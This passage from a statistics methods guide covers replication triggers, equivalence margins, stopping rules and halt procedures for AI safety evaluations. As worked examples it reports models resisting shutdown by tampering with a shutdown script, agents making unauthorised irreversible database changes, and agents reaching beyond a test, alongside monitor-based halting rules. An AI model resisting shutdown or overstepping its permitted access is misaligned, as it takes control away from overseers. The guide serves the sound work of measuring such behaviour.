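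In the shutdown pair, the rate fell by 8.4 points, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 14.7. This does not show that the two rates are equivalent within 5 points, so a trigger that fires whenever equivalence is in doubt would fire. But with 100 new runs it would have fired whatever the result, because the interval extends more than 5 points on either side of the estimate and could not fit inside a 5-point margin even if the two rates had been identical.

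Lakens gives a formula for the number of observations an equivalence test needs when the true difference is zero. For two sets of runs with the same rate *p* and a margin *m*, it becomes:

*n* per set = 2 × (*z*_α + *z*_β/2)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For tests at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 1.282. At Palisade's rate, a 5-point margin requires about 1,230 runs in each set. Since the original has only 1,000, the replication would need about 1,600. With a 3-point margin, no number of new runs would be enough, because the uncertainty in Palisade's 1,000 runs limits the chance of success to about 45%.

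The last kind of trigger is a *fixed band*, a range of results that the team will accept, set without accounting for sampling error. The five-point trigger in the shutdown example is a fixed band, and a gap of 8.4 points fires it. The team may choose the width by judging how large a difference would matter, and may take the centre from a theory.

The replication also tested an argument by Google DeepMind researchers that models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous, which implies that clear instructions should reduce the rate of resistance to zero. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, o4-mini resisted in 0 of 100 runs. BlueDot's write-up reports a standard error of zero and concludes that the new prompts fully eliminate the behaviour. But the usual standard error formula gives zero whenever every run has the same outcome. A true rate of 3% would still produce 100 runs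 without resistance about one time in twenty, so the data support a rate below about 3%. Claiming a rate below 0.3% would take about 1,000 runs without resistance.

### How often each rule would be right

The table below applies each rule to 100 new runs. The last two columns assume that the rate in the original test was exactly 23.4% and that it has since either stayed there or fallen to 15%.

| Rule | Cases of resistance that fire the trigger | Fires at 15? | False alarms if the rate is still 23.4% | Detection if the rate is now 15% |
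|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the original's 95% confidence interval | 20 or fewer, 27 or more | Yes | 48% | 93% |
| Fixed band of 5 points | 18 or fewer, 29 or more | Yes | 24% | 84% |
| Significance test, unpooled | 15 or fewer, 33 or more | Yes | 5% | 57% |
| Significance test, pooled | 14 or fewer, 33 or more | No | 3% | 46% |
| Outside the 95% prediction interval | 14 or fewer, 33 or more | No | 3% | 46% |
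| Equivalence within 5 points not shown | Any number | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The prediction interval rarely causes a false alarm, but with 100 runs it would miss a real fall to 15% more than half the time. The write-up is right that a gap of this size could easily be chance, but a replication with so few runs could not have distinguished chance from a real fall of more than a third in the rate.

More runs solve most of the problem. The prediction-interval rule would detect the same fall about 76% of the time with 200 new runs, 91% with 300, and almost always with 1,000. The plan has to set the number of runs in advance, because adding runs only when the team dislikes the result is a form of optional stopping.

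In preclinical cancer biology, the measured replication rate has depended heavily on the rule used to define success. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated experiments from 23 papers and could compare the original and new numbers for 97 positive effects. Of these, 18% replicated if the original effect had to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, 43% if the new effect had to fall inside the original's confidence interval, and 58% if the new effect had to fall inside the prediction interval. Only 3% of the new effects were at least as large as the originals.

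None of these figures is the true rate of replication. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 measures of reproducibility and found that each answers a different question. It also cites a simulation study in which no measure performed best under all conditions. A team therefore has to decide what it wants to know before it chooses a measure. If it wants to know whether o4-mini resists shutdown at all, 15 cases in 100 are enough to show that it does. If it wants to know whether the rate has changed, it needs a prediction interval or a test of the difference. If it wants to tell readers they can still rely on the published figure, it needs an equivalence test.

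### Setting an equivalence margin

A margin should depend on what people will do with the result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say there is no universal rule and the choice depends partly on the consequences of acting on a result. They suggest asking, for example, what the smallest result is that would change clinical practice. They also describe how a theory can supply the margin. If a drug weakens a muscle by half, and a pH shift would have to be about 0.3 units to explain that, a team that rules out any shift beyond 0.1 can look for another cause.

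*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of models with and without scaffolds, the programs that wrap a model, split up its task and pass on its outputs. The margin is 2 points, which the paper describes as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The overall effect of one scaffold, ReAct, was statistically significant but equivalent to zero within this margin. On individual benchmarks, only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. The paper points out that 2 points mean something different at a baseline of 98% than at 70%. At 98%, a 2-point fall doubles the number of failures.

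*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to decide whether eight models in one tier performed alike. It justifies the margin as small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 points between that tier and another. This is a weaker argument, because a difference can be small next to the spread between models and still matter to someone who has to use one of them. The gap also appears to come from the study's own results, so readers would want a dated record showing that the margin was set first. It helps that the paper also reports the results with margins of 3 and 7 points.

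When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the team has the resources to detect. This at least makes the study's limits visible. The drawback for a safety test is that a team with fewer resources can count larger effects as "no difference".

Some researchers calculate the equivalence margin after the fact, as the narrowest one their data would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures as bounds on how large an effect could still be, not as evidence of equivalence. One of its replications, with 33 observations, could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper calls that result inconclusive. Reporting it as "equivalent within 0.427" would present the same calculation as a favorable finding.

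Many teams skip the margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 public claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Compression here means storing the model with less precision to save memory. None of the claims included a margin stated in advance.

Singh also shows that an overall rate can stay the same while a model's behaviour changes. In 145 comparisons, a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of those comparisons the two models got different questions right. A trigger on the overall rate would miss this, so a team that cares about particular scenarios, such as those in which a model disables a safeguard, needs a separate trigger for them.

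When both models answer the same questions, the number of questions an equivalence test needs depends on how often only one model is right. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, but on 17.7% of the problems only one version was right. Singh calculates that a 2-point margin would need 2,730 problems for an 80% chance of success. This seems too low, because Singh's formula allows a 20% risk of failure on each side of the margin, while Lakens splits that 20% between the two sides. With Lakens's constants, the test would need about 3,780 problems, and with 2,730 it would succeed only about 60% of the time.

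### Weighing false alarms against missed changes

An investigation takes time, and a team that investigates every wobble will soon ignore its own trigger. The right balance depends on three things: the cost of a needless investigation, the cost of a missed change, and how likely a change is in the first place. The expected cost of a rule is:

P(no change) × false-alarm rate × cost of investigation + P(change) × miss rate × cost of a miss

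Suppose a team plans 100 runs and thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate of resistance has fallen to 15%, and otherwise expects no change. A needless investigation would take one day. If missing a change would also lose the team one day, the prediction interval loses the least time on average of the three rules below. If a miss would lose a week, the five-point band is best. If it would lose a month, the team should use the original's confidence interval and accept that nearly half of its sound replications will lead to an investigation.

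| Cost of a missed change | Prediction interval | Five-point band | Original's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 days | 0.2 days | 0.4 days |
| 7 days | 0.8 days | 0.4 days | 0.5 days |
| 30 days | 3.3 days | 1.2 days | 0.8 days |

The inputs are guesses, so a team should not take the decimals seriously. The exercise is still worth ten minutes because it often shows that doing more runs is better than any of these compromises. A team can also spend less time on false alarms by starting each investigation with a quick check, such as reading twenty transcripts, and going further only if that check finds something.

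Whatever the threshold, unexpectedly low results should set off the trigger as well as unexpectedly high ones. The 0 in 100 from the clearer prompts was welcome to anyone who thought the original alarm overblown, but a broken scorer that never registered a bypass would have given the same figure. The replicator reported that in the transcripts the model acknowledged the warning, stopped, and made no attempt to interfere with the shutdown script, which is evidence against a scoring fault. A two-sided trigger makes checking the transcripts compulsory in such cases.

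The two thresholds need not be equally far from the expected result. Lakens allows equivalence bounds that are wider on one side. If missing a rise in sabotage could lead someone to release a dangerous model, a team may reasonably investigate a rise of 4 points but a fall only if it reaches 8. The team should set a threshold on both sides and justify the difference in the plan by the consequences of missing a change in each direction.

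### Verdicts with a third outcome

The trigger determines only whether the team investigates, so the plan also needs a list of possible verdicts. If the only options are "replicated" and "not replicated", the team has to choose one even if the data support neither. Lakens lists four possible results of running both a test of difference and an equivalence test. The effect may be equivalent to zero, different from zero, both (real but too small to matter), or neither, which he calls undetermined.

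For the shutdown test, an ordered rule with a 5-point margin could read as follows. The numbers in the first step are illustrative.

1. If more than 2% of runs failed to finish, or a hand check of 50 transcripts finds more than one scoring error, the verdict is "cannot answer: faulty run".
2. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, the verdict is "replicated".
3. If the 95% interval lies entirely beyond the margin on one side, the verdict is "changed".
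4. In every other case the verdict is "cannot answer: too few runs".

For 15 cases in 100, the unpooled 95% interval for the fall runs from 0.9 to 15.9 points. Assuming the runs were sound, the verdict is "cannot answer", which describes the evidence better than either of the usual labels.

The check for faults comes first because a broken run can look just like a null result. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into code, registered a rule to check whether the run had executed as planned before asking whether it supported the hypothesis. "Not supported" could therefore refer only to a valid run. The study also fixed in advance which sentences could be written under each outcome, which left very little room to interpret the results generously. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) follows the same principle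 in its tests of an agent system, and counts a run that cannot be interpreted as a fact about the apparatus, never as a result about the agent.

A team can also leave part of the scale without a verdict. In their comparison of same-day and next-day agreement, Zhu and Zhang set 0.03 as the limit for ordinary noise and would interpret a result of 0.10 or more as a systematic effect of the extra day. They would report anything in between without a verdict. This avoids treating 0.029 and 0.031 as if they meant different things, although the middle zone still has sharp edges.

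"Cannot answer" can become an escape route, however. A team that dislikes a negative result can always say that the test was too small. The plan therefore needs a numerical condition for this verdict too. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, set such conditions for a study of AI agents that work in simulated business software. Each agent repeated the same tasks many times, and Khurdi compared the database before and after each run to see whether it had made an unauthorised and irreversible change. Before testing three held-out models, which had had no previous contact with the set-up, Khurdi fixed what each claim would need:

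| Claim | Condition fixed in advance | Result on the held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent damages the database in some runs of a task and not in others | At least two models with a damage rate clearly between 5% and 95% on some task | Two models, the bare minimum |
| No task leads to damage every time | At least 8 damaging runs to examine | 42 damaging runs, and no task that always failed |
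| A single test run usually misses the problem | At least 8 pairs of model and task with some damage | 5 pairs, so Khurdi reported the claim as underpowered |

A single run missed the damage 80% of the time in the development data and 57.5% of the time in the held-out data. Many papers would have presented the held-out result as confirmation because it was in the same direction, but the condition ruled that out. Khurdi also reports that the criteria led to the demotion of an early favourite among the findings.

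### A pre-registered test of agent economies

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, shows how a fixed band and a three-way verdict work together, and where they can go wrong. Qian, an independent researcher, tested two theories about groups of interacting agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Before the runs, Qian published the predictions, the bands and the decision rule in a dated public repository, along with a program to apply them.

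The decision rule had three steps, which Qian applied in order:

1. "Pass" if the main predictions of both theories fall within their bands.
2. "Clean negative" if the agents respond to the set-up but a main prediction fails by clearly more than the noise.
3. "Cannot answer" otherwise, with the name of the condition that prevented an answer and a statement of what would remove the obstacle.

**The gap law.** The first theory concerns what information is worth in a betting market. Qian created a small world with eight equally likely states. Each agent received a clue about the current state and reported a probability for each of the eight. Its money then went on the states in proportion to those probabilities, and whoever had backed the true state shared the pool. An agent's growth, *G*, is the average rate at which its wealth grows, on a logarithmic scale. Its claimed information, *I*, measures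 how far its clue moves its probabilities away from an even spread. All the agents face the same odds, so the odds cancel out when one agent's growth is subtracted from another's, and the theory predicts:

*G*ₐ − *G*_b = *I*ₐ − *I*_b

Qian measured both sides in nats, a unit of information in which a fair coin toss carries 0.693. The theory predicts a deviation of exactly zero, and Qian set a band of 0.05 nats to allow for imperfect reports. The largest deviation over every pair of agents in four arrangements of clues was 0.0457, so the prediction passed. It would have failed with a band of 0.045. Because the band was already public, Qian didn't need to argue that 0.0457 was close enough.

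The pass is weaker evidence about markets than it may seem because, as Qian notes, the equation holds automatically if agents report exactly the right probabilities. The test therefore mainly measured how accurate the model's probabilities were in a very simple world. The largest deviation arose because one agent was slightly too cautious about one of its clues.

Qian also collected the data behind that figure twice. On the first attempt, checks in the plan revealed serious faults. In the live betting market, for example, only 36% of the agents' bets were readable, because the agents ran out of space before they finished their answers. Qian corrected the instructions and repeated the affected parts, including the arrangement that produced the 0.0457. Qian kept the data that had passed the checks, under a rule that such data is "never re-rolled, in either direction". This protects the result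 as long as the checks concern how the runs were carried out and not their results. However, Qian already had the first set of results when writing the correction.

Other predictions about the market had their own bands. One involved two clues that were worthless alone but together revealed which of two states the world was in. The theory required a joint gain of at least 0.347 nats, and the model achieved 0.621. A supporting prediction failed because two agents with identical clues ended with nearly equal wealth in only two of five markets, when the prediction required at least four. Qian traced this to all-in betting, in which one unlucky difference ruins an agent permanently, and left the failure in the results.

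**The scaling law.** The second theory concerns whether a group of agents responds smoothly to incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a row. A reward of strength *g* drew them towards position 12, and a control bonus, γ, drew them towards position 0, where the designer wanted them. The group's misalignment was its average distance from position 0. The theory predicts that this distance is proportional to *Vg*/γ, where *V* is the variance of the agents' positions. The prediction applies only if the agents stay spread out.

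Qian therefore counted a combination of reward and bonus only if the variance *V* was at least 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents are scattered evenly. If fewer than six of the nine combinations qualified, the verdict would be "cannot answer". None qualified. The highest *V* in any of the 72 runs was 4.85, and the median was zero, because the agents nearly always gathered in one place. When the bonus exceeded the largest available reward, every agent went to position 0. Otherwise they mostly gathered at or near position 12, and when the two attractions were similar, where they ended up could depend on the random seed.

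The theory makes no claim about groups that have collapsed onto one point, so these results neither support nor refute it. Without the floor, someone could have read them either way, because the formula predicts almost no misalignment when *V* is near zero. The agents sat exactly on the target in three conditions, which would have looked like a success for the theory, and 10 to 12 positions away in the other six, which would have looked like a refutation. Qian could also rule out a misunderstanding of the task. In an $8.76 pilot with its own fixed thresholds, the agents had moved to the target when only the bonus was present and to the reward when only the reward was present.

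In the discussion, Qian goes somewhat further than the verdict allows. He or she concludes that the conditions the theory needs appear not to exist in real groups of language-model agents at any capability level tested, and reclassifies the theory as pure mathematics. The evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.8 and one much smaller model, in toy worlds of the same general kind. Qian acknowledges that agents with different goals, or with a reason to explore, might well stay spread out.

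The decision rule also had an avoidable flaw. It combined two separate questions into one verdict, so the study's official outcome is "cannot answer", even though every main prediction about the market passed. Qian also reports the two parts separately, which would have been unnecessary if the rule had given each question its own verdict.

The other flaw was a missing case. A supporting test compared the effects of changing the reward and changing the bonus, using a noise threshold calculated from the conditions that met the floor. No condition met the floor, so there was no threshold. Qian called the test inconclusive and declined to invent a replacement. Qian had tried the analysis program on mock data before the real runs, but evidently not on data in which no condition met the floor. A team can find such gaps with little effort by applying its rule to a few invented results, including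 the most extreme ones it can think of, and checking that each leads to exactly one verdict.

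## Deciding when to stop: enough data, a broken run, or danger

The triggers and verdicts described so far are for experiments that complete exactly the planned number of runs. Teams often want to stop sooner. The answer may look settled after 200 of 1,000 runs, a server may fail halfway through, or the model may do something dangerous.

Each of these reasons for stopping needs its own rule, because the results should play a different part in each decision. A team that stops because it has enough data is reacting to its results, so its statistics must account for that. A team that discards a broken run must decide without regard to the result, or it could discard any result it dislikes. A team that sees something dangerous must halt after a single event, without waiting for a test to reach significance.

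### The cost of looking early

Suppose the team in the shutdown example tests for a difference after every 200 runs, up to five times, and stops as soon as the *p*-value falls below 0.05. If there is no real difference, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The later tests here reuse the earlier data, which lowers the risk to about 14%, as Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969.

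Checking the data more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 checks and got a false alarm in 37.6% of cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking the *p*-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

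The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance. The team can still check early runs for crashes and scoring errors, as long as it doesn't change the number of runs based on the results. The drawback is that the team has to complete all 1,000 runs even when the first 200 would have been enough.

*Group-sequential* designs, which medical researchers have used since the 1970s, allow a few planned looks and set a stricter threshold for each. Pocock's version (1977) uses one threshold throughout. O'Brien and Fleming's (1979) makes it very hard to stop early and ends close to the usual 5%. For five looks, the *p*-value has to fall below these figures:

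| Runs completed | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's thresholds suit a team that expects a large difference and whose runs are expensive. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds suit a team that would stop early only for an overwhelming result and wants the final analysis to have almost as much statistical power as it would without interim checks.

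A plan can also include an optional extension. An entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry (2026) covers an experiment in which an AI decision-maker can sometimes avoid learning how its choice affects someone else. The plan is 40 runs per condition, with a possible increase to 80 under a preregistered stopping rule. Whether such a rule is sound depends on what triggers the extension. If a team tests at 40 runs, stops if the result is significant at the 0.05 level, and otherwise tests again at 80, its false-alarm rate is about 8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.029 for both tests brings the rate back to 5%.

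Unplanned extensions are harder to interpret. According to the dated log in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), the researchers added ten blocks of runs to one experiment after reading the first five. The log makes the order of events clear, but an ordinary 5% test no longer has a 5% false-positive rate when a sample grows this way.

### Evidence that survives any stopping time

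With an *e-value*, the team does not need to plan when it will look at the data. The method treats a test as a series of bets against a hypothesis. The team starts with one unit of money and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is true, the team has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying its money by 20. It can therefore check the total after every run and reject the hypothesis if the total reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In general, the threshold is 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the team will accept.

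The simplest bet that Zhou and colleagues describe is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of each result under the suspected rate by its probability under the rate being tested. Say the hypothesis is that a model misbehaves in at most 1% of runs, and the team suspects the rate is 5%. A run with misbehaviour (a hit) is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so each hit multiplies the evidence by 5. A clean run is slightly less likely at 5%, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

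If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

The bets then break even on average, and at any lower rate they lose money. Three hits multiply the evidence by 125, and 44 clean runs reduce that to 20.4, so three hits within 47 runs are enough to reject the hypothesis.

If the same running total instead falls to 1/20, the team can reject the hypothesis that the model misbehaves in 5% of runs or more. The table gives both boundaries.

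| Hits so far | Rejects "at most 1%" if the last hit came by run | Rejects "at least 5%" if no further hit comes by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 73 |
| 1 | – | 113 |
| 2 | 7 | 153 |
| 3 | 47 | 193 |
| 4 | 87 | 233 |

If the true rate is 5%, the team will need just under 90 runs on average to reject "at most 1%". The actual false-alarm rate is about 3%, because the hit that triggers the rejection usually pushes the total well past 20.

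Being free to stop at any moment requires more runs. A team that fixes its sample size beforehand can rule out a rate of 5% with 59 clean runs, while a team using the e-value needs 73.

A larger drawback is that the team has to choose the suspected rate in advance. With a bet on 5%, the clean runs outweigh the hits whenever the true rate is below about 2.5%. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs will probably never trip the test, even though the claim of "at most 1%" is false. The team should bet on the smallest rate that would matter, or split its bet between several rates. Zhou and colleagues also describe bets that adapt to the data collected so far.

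The calculation also assumes that, if the hypothesis is true, each run has at most a 1% chance of a hit regardless of earlier results. Repeating one scenario breaks this assumption. If the model misbehaves often in that scenario and never in the others, three hits in a row may all come from it even though the overall rate is below 1%. Drawing a scenario at random for every run avoids the problem.

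Zhou and colleagues developed their method for audits in which the tester hunts for weaknesses, choosing each case in light of the last. The tester cannot estimate an average failure rate from these deliberately difficult cases, but can test the claim that the system meets a required standard on every reasonably common type of input. The guarantee against false alarms still holds. In their experiments, this sometimes led to a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. A failed audit proves that a weakness exists, but a pass is reassuring only if the tester searched well enough to have found one.

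### When there are no hits at all

Safety tests often end without a single hit. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the hit rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*. This limit is the rate *p* that would still produce *n* clean runs 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean runs, for example, the limit is about 1%.

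One hit raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a team that wants to claim a rate below 1% would then need about 475 runs. Planning for 300 runs and extending to 475 if a single hit turns up is optional stopping again. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass that test about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Restarting the count after each hit is much worse. If a team explains away every hit and waits for 300 clean runs in a row, it will get them after about 1,900 runs on average, even if the model misbehaves in 1% of runs.

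### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A team that wants to estimate a score, rather than reject a particular hypothesis, can stop once the estimate is precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool for this that the UK AI Security Institute released in August 2026. As results arrive, optstop calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and prior assumptions. It ends data collection when this range is narrower than a width the user has chosen.

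The tool applies this rule at two levels. It stops repeating a single question once the answers are clear enough, and it stops testing a model on a whole task once the average score is clear enough. If narrowing the interval enough would take an impractical number of runs, the tool can also stop once more data barely narrows it.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middling and high performance. In each, the test ran to its full length of about 2,000 trials, and optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by between 57.2% and 97.3%. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

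These savings provide little evidence about rare misbehaviour. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, and optstop becomes more cautious only below 1%, where it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. Pilditch tested that safeguard separately.

A simplified calculation shows why the extra caution matters. Suppose a team starts with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, and sees no hits. Its 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 points after 81 runs, but a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 44% chance of producing no hits in 81 runs. If the team multiplies the width by five, it needs 416 runs without a hit, and the same model has only a 1.5% chance of producing that result.

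The safeguard applies only to low scores, so the team has to score misbehaviour as 1 and good behaviour as 0. If it does the reverse, a model that behaves well 99.5% of the time scores very high and gets no extra caution. Pilditch also recommends shuffling the scenarios, since a test that starts with the mildest ones might otherwise stop before it reaches the severe ones.

#### Bayesian intervals and error guarantees

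In Bayesian statistics, the reason for stopping does not change what the team can infer from the data about the true rate, so the team can compute its interval the same way whenever it stops. This justification is only as good as the prior and the statistical model. The interval will be right as often as stated when averaged over all the rates that are plausible under the prior, but it may be wrong more often for the actual rate of the model under test, which may be what a safety team wants to know about.

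*CELEUS* (2026) explains that a 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time if a tester keeps updating it and uses it to decide when to stop. With rates, this happens because the interval is narrowest when the estimate is close to 0% or 100%, so a team that happens to see no hits stops earlier than one that sees a hit.

*CELEUS* builds its intervals from e-values instead. It tests every possible value of the score and keeps those it has not yet rejected. The resulting interval contains the true value at every moment of the test with at least the stated probability. The method still reached its target precision with 54 to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the alternatives tested, although this figure is not comparable with Pilditch's, whose baseline is the full-length test.

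For a capability score that needs to be accurate to within a few points, optstop's small errors hardly matter. But if someone will rely on the claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, it is worth doing extra runs to get an error guarantee that holds for any stopping time.

### A rule that withdraws a claim

Researchers can also decide in advance when they will give up a claim. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied AI agents whose search tool had stopped returning anything useful. They tested a fix in which the surrounding software made an agent answer once it had judged five results in a row useless. Before the main runs, they registered a rule that if the fix's main test failed on two of the three smaller models, they would withdraw the claim that it helps. The rule did not trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average success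 rate rose from 26.3% to 32.8%.

Under such a rule, researchers withdraw a claim if at least two of the three tests fail. If the fix works and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, they will wrongly withdraw the claim about 10% of the time. If the fix does nothing and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the claim will survive less than 1% of the time. Both figures assume that the three tests are independent, which is only roughly true when the models answer the same questions.

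The study's main finding was that most agents kept searching with the failing tool, even though they judged its results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Without the fix, Qwen3-8B answered after five such judgments on only 1 of 292 questions. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly, if at all. A team that lets AI agents run its experiments should therefore put its stopping rules in the program that launches the runs.

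### When a run breaks

A *void run* is a run that the team excludes because of how it was executed, under a rule that does not refer to the result. This prevents the team from repeating only the comparisons that disappoint it. Allowing even one such repeat raises the false-alarm rate of a 5% test to almost 10%.

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, shows how a team can settle these matters beforehand. Otterson planted small bugs in programs and counted how many of them AI-written software tests would catch. One language model wrote the first set of tests, and a second model then tried to catch the bugs that remained. The second of two experiments had these rules:

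- Draw at most three first sets of tests for each repetition, and at most seven for each program.
- Accept or reject a first set only on technical checks, never on the number of bugs it catches.
- Measure the first set again before continuing from it. If the measurement differs, discard the whole repetition and draw a replacement.
- Rerun a crashed run once. If it crashes again, record the result as missing.
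- Never rerun a run that produced a valid score.

The software enforced the rules, which were triggered twice. The first case involved a bug that survived one measurement but not the next because a test gave inconsistent results. Otterson discarded that repetition and replaced it. In the second case, a time limit in an external tool killed a run, which used its one rerun and finished normally. All 20 planned repetitions produced valid results.

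The first experiment had less complete rules and went less smoothly. Otterson attempted one combination of program and method five times, and wrote down only before the last attempt that another failure would make the result missing. That attempt also failed, so the result was treated as missing. About 62% of the recorded spending in the first experiment went on work that did not count, compared with less than 1% in the second. Otterson had also repaired the software between the two experiments, so the new rules explain only part of the improvement.

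#### Void run or failed run?

Some faults come from the system being tested. In Otterson's second experiment, the wordier of two models sometimes hit the limit on answer length. The plan counted a cut-off answer as a failure that caught no bugs. In one repetition, the wordier model was therefore credited with no bugs while the other caught 39, which is more than half of the total difference between them. Leaving out that repetition reduces the average difference in catch rate from 17.8 to 12.9 percentage points.

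A cut-off answer counts as a failure if the experiment measures how well a model works in practice with its usual limits, but if the aim is to find out what the model is capable of, the run is void and the limit needs to go up. The team has to choose between these rules before it knows which model benefits.

Excluding crashed runs can also bias a safety test when the behaviour being tested causes crashes. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 150 of 1,000 runs, and tampering with the shutdown script crashes a fifth of those, while only 2% of the other runs crash. The team discards 47 runs and finds resistance in 120 of the remaining 953, or 12.6% instead of 15%. To guard against this, a plan can require two more calculations, one that counts every crashed run as resistance and one that counts none. Here they give 16.7% and 12.0%. If the two figures lead to different verdicts, the test is inconclusive.

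#### Changed hardware

Xu and Chen (2026) had to stop partway through *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a study of how prompts and settings affect a fixed model's score. Their hosting account ran out of money, and the hosting company shut down the machine. They copied its disk to another machine with the same type of graphics processor (GPU).

Their plan already had a rule for a change of GPU. They repeated a check that the models' outputs did not depend on how many requests the server handled at once. They also reran 900 earlier calls for each of three models. Every repeated output matched the original exactly, so they kept the results from the first machine. They discarded the one evaluation that the shutdown had interrupted and reran it from the start.

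An exact match is a strict standard, but it was realistic here because Xu and Chen controlled the server and had set it up to give repeatable outputs. Commercial services often give different answers to identical requests, so the rule there would have to check whether rates agree within a margin the team had set from a pilot.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* dealt with a failed GPU by keeping each comparison on one machine. The study ran in blocks, each containing all eight conditions. After the failure, the researchers moved the remaining blocks to a different type of GPU. One block had only three completed runs, and finishing it on the new machine would have mixed the effect of the hardware with the effect they wanted to measure. They therefore reran the whole block and kept the three original runs as exploratory data. They also relaunched, once each, seven runs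 that had crashed before producing any result. This was safe because there were no results from those runs that could have influenced the decision to relaunch them.

#### Limits on reruns and spending

A budget is also a stopping rule, and it can bias a study if the team decides what to cut after seeing some results. *When the harness decides success* (2026), a study of AI agents, reduced the rest of its experiment to a minimal version at a planned cost check, when the researchers already knew the results of two sets of runs. In two later sets, they raised a limit on output length and replaced one run after seeing how the affected runs ended, so three of the eight runs that counted in these sets used the old limit. They list all of these changes, but nobody can tell whether they would have made the same cuts if the first results had been different.

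A better plan states the spending limit and the order in which to drop conditions if money runs short. It should also reserve some money for reruns. In the last of their four studies, Xu and Chen set a limit of 700 yuan and estimated that they had spent 291.

Void rules can be too strict. In that same study, any recorded deviation made every claim merely descriptive. The plan required the researchers to compute and log digital fingerprints of all their prompts before the replication runs began, but they computed them only as each evaluation ran. After they had read the results, a reviewer pointed out that this counted as a deviation. The researchers applied the rule, and five claims that had met their criteria lost their verdicts, although none of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed. Under a graded rule, they would first have checked whether the fault could have affected the results.

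### When a run is dangerous

Many large medical trials have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial. The committee sees results for each treatment during the trial, which the investigators usually do not. A charter agreed beforehand specifies how often the members meet, which outcomes they review and what would lead them to recommend stopping. They may recommend stopping if a treatment clearly works, if it does harm or if the trial can no longer answer its question. They commonly require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In 1989, researchers stopped two drugs early in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial because more patients were dying on them than on placebo.

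The committee advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision. The committee can also recommend a halt for a reason the charter did not foresee. The charter is useful because it settles who will review what, and how often, before anyone knows the results.

A dangerous event in an AI experiment may need a faster response. If an agent reaches a computer outside its test, the team has no reason to wait for a second case. It can let its monitoring software halt the run immediately. But a monitor that raises a false alarm in one run in 1,000 will interrupt an experiment of 1,000 runs at least once 63% of the time. If every false alarm costs a week, the team will soon switch the monitor off. The rule therefore needs a quick check for alarms and a slower process for confirmed events, for example:

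| Sign | Who may halt | What must happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags an attempt to reach outside the test | The monitoring software, automatically | A colleague reads the transcript the same day and confirms a false alarm |
| An agent has acted outside the test | Anyone on the team | The team closes the route, tests the fix, and gets approval from someone outside the project |
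| The same thing happens again after a fix | Anyone on the team | The experiment ends, and any successor needs a new plan |

These rules make an experiment easy to halt and hard to restart. The people who run it are well placed to notice trouble, but they are also the ones who most want to finish.

#### The halts of summer 2026

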